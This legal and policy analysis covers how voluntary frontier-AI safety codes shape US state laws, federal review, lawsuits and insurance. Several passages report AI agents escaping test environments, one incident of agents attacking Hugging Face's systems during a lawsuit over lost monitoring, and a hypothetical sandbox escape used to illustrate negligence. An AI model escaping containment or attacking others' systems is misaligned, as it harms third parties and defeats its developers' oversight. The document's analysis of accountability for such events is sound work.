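In SB 53, the legislature stated outright that the law grew out of a voluntary code, a link scholars usually have to infer from similar wording. It found that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public, and it concluded that reporting must become mandatory. New York's act contains almost the same wording.

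Several specific duties in the state laws also began as voluntary commitments. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, and developers' frameworks must now cover this. The companies also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, which they mostly did in "system cards", documents released with new models. The state laws require a report with each release, and a system card that contains the right information meets this requirement, so a careful developer could continue much as before. As under the Seoul commitments, developers can change their approach if they publish their reasons, but they now have 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification.

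SB 53 also keeps a weakness of the Seoul text by not requiring outside assessment. A large developer must report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but if none were, it can comply by saying so.

None of the three states turned the most demanding Seoul promise into a general duty. Companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce far enough. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying such models, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS illustrates the gap with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations, as the Seoul commitments would suggest. No authority could have forced Anthropic to restrict access, and another company might have released the model to the public.

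The promise to hold back a dangerous model can still become enforceable for an individual developer, but only if the developer writes it into its framework. The duty to comply with the framework then covers that promise too.

Some provisions in the state laws have no real counterpart in the early pledges. The Seoul commitments do not mention whistleblowers, but California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation. Fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to a government are also new. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

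### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a framework Anthropic had proposed to legislators. It found that the strictest bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the senator who later wrote SB 53, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts.

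SB 53 was weakened before it passed. One version required annual outside audits from 2030, a date that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. An analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another change lets developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months, instead of making the assessments public.

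New York also weakened its RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to CSIS, legislators also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once its text was final.

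The pattern rests on only six bills, and two of them, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending when CSIS wrote. Lobbying could easily explain it even if legislators did not admire industry practice, since the same few companies lobbied everywhere and a company has little reason to fight a duty it already performs. This matters for voluntary codes because it suggests that legislatures find it much easier to require something once the leading developers are doing it.

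Illinois kept its audit requirement, although California and New York had both dropped theirs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going a significant step further than either. The alarm over Mythos that spring may have helped the requirement survive. The companies may also have objected less to a third state's law because they already had to comply with two.

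### A way in for outside documents

All three laws let developers meet some or all of their requirements by following a designated document written elsewhere. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but if it opts in and then departs from the document, it violates SB 53. Federal guidance that is not legally binding could therefore become binding on every developer that chose it. New York has a similar provision. In Illinois, a designated document can substitute for the entire act, but only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

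Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have counted a developer as meeting some of its duties if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 has no such provision.

### The federal review before release

The federal government's first formal process for reviewing frontier models is voluntary. After Mythos appeared, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only once they had "been proven safe". President Trump withdrew one version of the order over worries that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

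The version Trump signed on 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, asks developers to let the government examine certain unreleased models for up to 30 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design the process. Liu notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A developer can decline the review, and can release a model despite the reviewers' concerns.

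Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) predicts that taking part in the review "may become an industry norm", and there is some evidence for this. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluates their models before release, so another large developer that refused would face pressure to explain why.

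The government also has more coercive tools. Ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was separate from the review process, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate has good reason to consider it.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. It fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

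1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and to make sure it doesn't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and see that problems get fixed.

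The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations, and commit to them in the meantime.

The "morally binding" accord specifies no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. His list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving the public.

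Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that an administration task force had adopted its charter in October. The task force agreed on the December and January deadlines with the companies. Besides hiring an outside auditor, each company is to set up its internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor can test a company's controls only against the company's own documents or the auditor's own idea of good practice. The accord, as reported, also has no rules on who counts as independent, so a company could hire a friendly consultant. This may not matter if the companies pick reputable firms.

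The law requiring outside audits came before the companies' promise, the reverse of the usual order. Illinois made audits compulsory in July, more than two months before the companies promised them in Washington. A signatory covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor in 2028 anyway, so for that company the accord mainly brings the date forward by a year.

### Attempts to write federal law

Liu notes that people working on AI policy called on Congress to make the pre-release review mandatory as soon as Executive Order 14409 came out. Neither the review nor the accord has become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei described it similarly, but Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

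The most developed federal proposal that CSIS discusses is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Its part on frontier models uses the main elements of the state laws, such as published frameworks and risk assessments. It adds independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' safety work, following a model that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. The bill would also pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years.

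This was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill, and its prospects looked poor by the autumn. Duball wrote at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive". If Congress does act, the draft suggests it would start from California's requirements, which were based on what developers were already doing.

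### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that holds developers to their own frameworks creates the most legal risk for the developer that promised the most. Suppose two developers are about to release models with worrying biological abilities. The first has written in its framework, "We will not release a model above our biological threshold until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards." The second has written, "We consider outside input on safeguards where appropriate." Both release their models without outside testing. In California, the first developer has broken the law and could owe $1 million, while the second has probably not broken it. The first can switch to the softer wording before its next release if it publishes the change and a justification in time.

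One reply is that the laws set minimum content. A framework that didn't mention outside assessment would break SB 53, since that is one of the ten required subjects. But California requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, and the second developer's sentence arguably does that. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects, and a sentence without detail is less likely to meet that standard. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. Developers are unlikely to keep a separate framework for each state, so a strict reading in New York would probably improve what Californians see as well. But a company could still describe a weak procedure in great detail, and no rule in any of the three states sets a maximum level of risk.

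The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says outside its framework, which makes it more useful than it first appears. The second developer can't safely tell customers that independent experts vet all its models when its framework promises no such vetting and none has taken place. It has to be as vague with customers as it is in its framework, or risk a penalty.

Illinois relies on audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes.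 The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy.

An audit would work well for the first developer, because the auditor would ask for the two laboratories' reports and find none. The second developer would be harder to catch, because the audit covers compliance and an auditor can't fail a framework merely for being unambitious. But the auditor would still ask who considered outside input, when, and why they decided against it, and a company that had never thought about it would have no good answer. An audit can at least turn a vague promise into a duty to have a process and keep records of it.

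Some people put more faith in public comparison, because once every large developer has to cover the same ten subjects, anyone can compare the frameworks and see which are evasive. Outside groups were already making such comparisons before the laws took effect, and the results that CSIS collects are discouraging. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates risk management, gave its best performer 34%. Poor grades evidently didn't shame the industry into good frameworks. Standard headings will make comparisons easier and fairer, but there is little sign so far that customers choose a model by its developer's grade.

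The objection is therefore strongest in California, where the law has been in force longest, and weaker in New York if its office uses its powers. How much vagueness the laws cause also depends on the size of the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3% of turnover. A penalty as small as $1 million gives a developer little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to delete promises from its framework. Its lawyers are more likely to worry that a customer or an injured third party could use the framework against it in court.

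## How courts use codes as evidence of care and as public promises

A court can take a code of practice into account even if no statute or contract requires anyone to follow it. In a negligence case, the code helps to show what a reasonable developer would have done. In a deception case, the developer's public promise to follow the code, or its own framework, matters because the law forbids businesses to mislead people. The same facts can win one kind of case and lose the other, since a developer may exaggerate its precautions despite taking reasonable care, or act recklessly without having promised anything.

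### What an injured party has to prove

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues for negligence, it has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by taking too little care. It also has to prove that the breach caused the shutdown and that the shutdown caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

Codes mostly help a plaintiff prove breach, and even a plaintiff with an excellent code on its side can lose on another element, such as duty. Duty is usually easy to establish when someone suffers a physical injury that the defendant could have foreseen. Courts are much more cautious about finding a duty when the plaintiff has lost only money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles recover their lost income, because the leak had not damaged their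 property or injured them. A shop that loses a week's sales because of a runaway AI agent could have the same problem.

### Two tugboats without radios

The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owners pointed out that most tugs didn't carry receivers.

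Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Industry custom is therefore evidence of what care requires, but the court makes the final decision.

A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals also skip outside testing. A plaintiff who shows that every rival does test doesn't automatically win either, though a jury would probably find that persuasive. A code is also weaker evidence of custom than it looks, because companies may not follow what they sign. If sixteen companies sign a commitment and half of them ignore it, the document proves that they knew about the precaution, but not that taking it was normal.

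Medicine has traditionally been an exception. In malpractice cases, many American courts let the profession's customs determine what care a doctor owes. AI developers would benefit from similar deference, but courts have given them no reason to expect it.

A company's own safety rules can also count against it in court, though how much depends on the state. The California Supreme Court held in 1968 that a jury may consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required. New York's highest court was more protective of defendants in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), where a patron was hurt when another fell on her in the dark. Ushers had not escorted the latecomer, as the opera house's guidelines required. The court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A company whose safety framework goes beyond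 reasonable care therefore faces more legal risk in California than in New York.

### The Hand formula with invented numbers

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Hand put the test for breach into algebra. A precaution is required when its cost B is less than the probability of the accident P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer wants its agents to practise hacking inside a closed test environment. It could first pay outside specialists $2 million to look for ways out. Without that check, there is a 3% chance that the agents escape and do $100 million of damage to other people. The expected damage, P × L, is $3 million, which is more than the check costs, so the developer is careless if it skips the check.

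That calculation assumes the check removes the whole risk. A check that cuts the chance of an escape from 3% to 0.5% prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million (2.5% of $100 million) and is still worth its cost. If it cuts the chance only to 2%, it prevents $1 million of expected loss, and the formula no longer requires it.

Suppose the agents escape and a victim sues. The developer's lawyers argue that nobody expected this, and that a sensible estimate of P beforehand would have been one in a thousand, making P × L only $100,000. They add that the check would have delayed a release by a month, so its real cost was $30 million.

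A code helps the victim answer both arguments, because it helps to prove that the developer foresaw the risk and that the precaution was feasible. Signatories of the EU's GPAI code, for example, agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, so a signatory can hardly claim that it never considered that risk. And if the code recommends this kind of check and three competitors carried it out without delaying their releases, the developer's objection to the $30 million looks like an excuse.

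It doesn't supply the 3% or the $100 million. Experts will have to argue over those figures, and for the worst risks they may be unable to settle them. If a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies spending $1 million on prevention and a one-in-ten-thousand chance justifies $100 million. Specialists' estimates differ by more than that factor of 100. In practice, jurors rarely do the calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done, and a list of precautions that the industry itself drew up may help them more than the formula.

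### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

AI compliance advisers sometimes claim that voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework already have legal force, because courts will judge developers by them whether or not the developers have adopted them. The usual reply is that certification almost never decides a case, since it doesn't guarantee a win and a company can win without it by showing that its own methods were good enough.

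A certificate of compliance with a code does not settle whether a company took reasonable care. In September 2013 an assessor certified that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard, a private code. Within about three months, hackers had stolen the details of some 40 million cards. Banks sued for negligence, and in December 2014 a federal judge let the main claim proceed despite the certificate. In a more extreme case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system while it was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone.

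The reply is right about certificates, but it does not fully refute the claim. A certificate shows that an assessor approved of a company's procedures at some point, while the lawsuit is about what the company did on a particular day. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI and does not certify that any model is safe. A plaintiff who uses a code against a company has an easier task, because showing that the company skipped one specific precaution may be enough. "Legal force" is still too strong a term. These standards can be strong evidence, but a judge or jury is free to disregard them.

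### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show how much care was reasonable or prove that the company meant to mislead consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

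The FTC has treated a company's claim to follow a voluntary code as a public promise at least once. In 2012 it alleged that Google had broken an earlier order by falsely telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies. It also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code, a set of privacy rules that online advertisers had written for themselves. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case without admitting the allegations.

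States have their own consumer protection laws. State attorneys general enforce them, and consumers can often sue under them too. California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It defines "fraudulent" broadly, to include any practice likely to deceive members of the public.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that false-advertising law could apply to a company's statements about its labor practices. Nike had answered critics of its Asian factories with letters and press releases about working conditions there and the code of conduct its suppliers had to follow. An activist sued, alleging that the statements were false. Nike argued that free speech protected them as part of a public debate. The court ruled against Nike, four to three, because the company was describing its own operations to people who might buy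 its shoes. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that describes its safety testing to potential customers can't treat the description as mere opinion.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in state court in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

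The central charge in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI made misleading public statements about its testing and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI allegedly assured people that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain the models.

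OpenAI allegedly left out or removed safeguards from experimental models while it trained and tested them. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

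California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its internal policies, including its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire. OpenAI allegedly never put in place the continuous monitoring the framework called for. If the report is accurate, the state's top lawyer is using a company's voluntary framework against it in court, which is close to what advocates of these codes hoped for.

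The dispute also concerns disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

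The suit has two legal bases. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers both the misleading statements and the allegedly unsafe testing. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road. Bonta argues that reckless testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. California courts have stretched the doctrine a long way before, when they held paint companies liable for having promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Other states are less receptive. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory about opioids in 2021.

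Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. The orders could matter most for the future of AI codes, because if a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test continuously, as its framework allegedly promised, failing to do so could put the company in contempt of court.

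OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models since the attack, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found.

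The tug owners made that last argument in 1932. It might help to show that OpenAI took as much care as its competitors, but a court could still decide that the whole industry was lagging. It is a weaker answer to a charge of deception, because if OpenAI knew that nobody could reliably contain such agents, its alleged assurances of strict control are harder to excuse. A better defence is that OpenAI also warned the public. Bonta himself notes that it had been talking about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so its lawyers can argue that no reasonable customer thought the danger was under control. They can also question whether people who pay for ChatGPT care how OpenAI isolates its experiments, though business customers who trust the company with their data probably do.

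### The missing claim under SB 53

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and press accounts of the suit don't mention an SB 53 claim. Such a claim would seem natural, since SB 53 requires a developer like OpenAI to follow its own framework.

The omission of SB 53 is a little surprising, particularly if the complaint does accuse OpenAI of ignoring its framework's monitoring rules. One possible reason is that SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, and OpenAI could argue that this attack was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious but well short of a billion dollars in damage. Another possible reason is that SB 53 is less than a year old and courts have barely considered it, whereas the Unfair Competition Law has decades of rulings. SB 53 could still enter the case through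 the Unfair Competition Law, under which a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice.

The size of the penalties may have mattered too. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation and the older law only $2,500, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation of the older law. With two defendants, its penalties reach $1 million after 200 violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Nobody knows yet how a court would count misleading statements about AI safety.

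### Other suits that use safety promises

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for both negligence and deception. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market while falsely assuring users that it was safe. The state also wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers, according to the privacy group EPIC.

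Much of Florida's evidence concerns a safety process that OpenAI had but allegedly rushed. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes allegations that the company spent one week evaluating its GPT-4o model and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted longer. The team responsible for catastrophic risks later allegedly admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Such evidence can be more damaging than an outside code because the company's own experts thought more testing was needed.

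Private plaintiffs make similar arguments. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contrasts the same shortened testing with Altman's public reply to a departing safety researcher: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." The reply names no precaution or date, so it is nearly useless to the lawyers as a promise, but it is more useful as an admission that the company knew its safety work was unfinished.

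A woman suing as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That case will test how far a developer's duty to strangers extends.

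The most direct attempt to enforce a voluntary commitment is a Hawaii resident's suit asking a federal court to hold OpenAI to safety standards the company had publicly endorsed. The plaintiff explains the suit in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. OpenAI first responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. It has a point, because a judge who turned a general pledge into rules for a whole company would be doing something close to legislating. The defence is much weaker in an ordinary injury case, where a court only has to decide whether one defendant took reasonable care.

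Boone reported that at least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot before California sued in November, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company in August as part of a deceptive trade practices investigation. But no court appears to have relied on a frontier AI code or a developer's safety framework to decide a case. The first White House commitments are more than three years old, whereas a federal court cited the IBA's Conflicts Guidelines two years after they came out. It is too early to conclude much from the difference, because serious accidents with frontier models are recent and lawsuits are slow.

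### Why a good code may never reach a verdict

Most lawsuits settle. Nike settled with its critic in 2003 for $1.5 million, and no court decided whether its statements about its factories were true. Target settled with the banks. Companies have a strong reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so courts are least likely to issue the rulings that would establish a code's legal weight. A settlement with a state is more useful than a private one because it often includes a public court order, which can contain specific safety measures. The order binds only that company, though, and other judges don't have to follow it.

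Causation is probably the hardest part of a negligence case about AI. A victim has to show that the skipped precaution would have prevented the harm. This was fairly easy with the tugs, since other crews had heard the forecast and stayed safe. With a chatbot, the developer can argue that longer testing would not have found the problem, or that the user would have acted the same way regardless. National Law Review notes that a particular answer from a language model doesn't trace to any identifiable piece of programming, and even the developer may not know why the model gave it. Cases about runaway agents may be easier to prove, because logs record what the agents did and when an alarm should have gone off.

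The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to prove their claims. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements. Breaking a voluntary code doesn't trigger that second presumption, so a victim would have to rely on the AI Act itself and use the GPAI code to explain what the Act requires.

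Many claims fail because the code was carefully worded, before the court considers causation. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by foreign factory workers who said Walmart had failed to enforce its code of conduct for suppliers. The judges held that the code gave Walmart the right to inspect factories, but that Walmart had never promised to inspect them. The same court ruled in 2017 that Hewlett-Packard had not misled its shareholders by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". An AI developer whose code says it "may" use certain safeguards, or "aims" to test thoroughly, has a similar defence.

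Even firmer wording can be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released this model without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Although an author can often plead ambiguity in its own text, doing so is risky in a deception case because the court asks what a reasonable reader would have understood, whatever the author meant.

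Defendants can also use codes as evidence of care. A developer that fully followed an accepted code will tell the jury that it did what the experts asked, and juries often believe that. If the code is weak, it can protect the whole industry from liability for harm that a stricter one would have prevented. *The T.J. Hooper* lets a court reject this defence, but the plaintiff has to convince the court that the experts were wrong.

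Courts have occasionally held organisations liable for the codes they wrote. In the early 1980s the American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards most American blood banks followed, declined to recommend an indirect test that would have screened out many donors with HIV. A man who caught the virus from a transfusion in 1984 sued the association, and in 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that it was 30% responsible. That ruling gives industry bodies a reason to keep their codes up to date, but it could also make cautious organisations reluctant to write one.

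Like the state laws on safety frameworks, deception law can reward a developer for promising less. If California wins against OpenAI, developers' lawyers may well weaken the claims on company websites, for example by cutting "constant oversight" to "oversight", which would give future plaintiffs less to quote. But SB 53 prevents developers from saying nothing, and business customers ask detailed questions before they buy. A developer can also mislead people by omission, if it mentions its monitoring but not how often the monitoring fails. Negligence law doesn't reward promising less, because a victim can argue that a precaution was reasonable whether or not the developer promised it.

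## Insurers that make a code a condition of cover

If a developer loses a lawsuit and has insurance that covers the claim, the insurer pays some of the bill. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to care whether its customers follow a code. It can make compliance a condition of cover before anyone is hurt, without a statute or a court ruling, because a policy is a contract and the insurer usually drafts it.

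Insurers have helped make voluntary codes binding before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes have legal force only once a state or town adopts them. Almost all do, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly.

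### From application form to refused claim

A code starts to become a condition of cover when insurers ask about it on their application forms. The ABI, the British insurers' trade association, lists questions that companies may be asked when they apply for cyber insurance, such as whether they encrypt data, install security patches regularly and use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password). An insurer could easily add a question about the GPAI code. A developer that answered no would have to explain why, which is enough to make the code expected practice.

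An insurer can offer a lower premium to customers that follow a code, or refuse to insure those that don't. Once the policy makes following the code a condition of cover, the customer has a contractual duty to follow it.

Exclusions remove certain losses from cover but leave the policy in place. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early cyber policies, all of which excluded losses caused by failing to back up files or to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security.

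These terms matter only if the insurer checks compliance. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) examines an insurer's decision whether to audit a customer that has been hacked. If an audit shows that the customer never had the security it reported, the insurer can refuse to pay the claim. But audits are expensive, and the insurer pays for them even when the customer was honest. If it never audits, customers can take the discount without adopting the security measures.

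Insurers sometimes enforce their terms. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks. English law gives policyholders more protection. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer usually can't refuse a claim over a broken safety term if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

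A loosely worded AI code is nearly useless as a condition of cover because an insurer would have trouble proving a breach. Proving that a developer broke a promise to seek outside input "where appropriate" would be much harder than checking whether a server requires a second password.

### When a discount repays the cost

The figures in this example are invented. A software company sells AI agents to hospitals and pays $400,000 a year for liability insurance. Its insurer offers a discount if an auditor certifies that the company follows a safety code. Certification costs $150,000 in the first year and $60,000 each year after that.

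| Company's gain or loss | 25% discount ($100,000) | 10% discount ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| First year | –$50,000 | –$110,000 |
| Each later year | +$40,000 | –$20,000 |
| Total after three years | +$30,000 | –$150,000 |

The company never recovers its costs with the smaller discount, but with the larger one it does so in the third year, provided it stays with an insurer that gives the same discount.

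The size of the discount depends on how much the insurer thinks the code reduces the risk of a claim. Suppose the average payout is $5 million and the annual premium is $400,000. If certification cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 5% to 3%, the insurer saves an average of $100,000 a year and can take up to 25% off the premium. An underwriter who thinks the chance falls only to 4.2% expects to save $40,000 and can offer no more than 10%. An effective code may therefore earn only a small discount because the insurer can't tell how well it works.

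If the company has to pay the first $1 million of any claim, reducing the risk of a claim by two percentage points also saves it an average of $20,000 a year. Together with the 10% discount, that covers the running cost of certification but never recovers the extra cost of the first year.

Making certification a condition of cover is much more powerful than offering a discount for it. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. If a company needs insurance to keep a hospital contract worth $500,000 a year in profit, and no insurer will cover it without certification, it will get certified even without a discount.

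### Silence, exclusions and a few specialists

Most business insurance policies in force date from before companies used generative AI widely, and they neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, according to CSIS's summary of the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. Silent cover doesn't require companies to follow a code, since an insurer that hasn't priced a risk has no reason to attach conditions to it.

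Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI instead. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) related to generative AI from general liability policies. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

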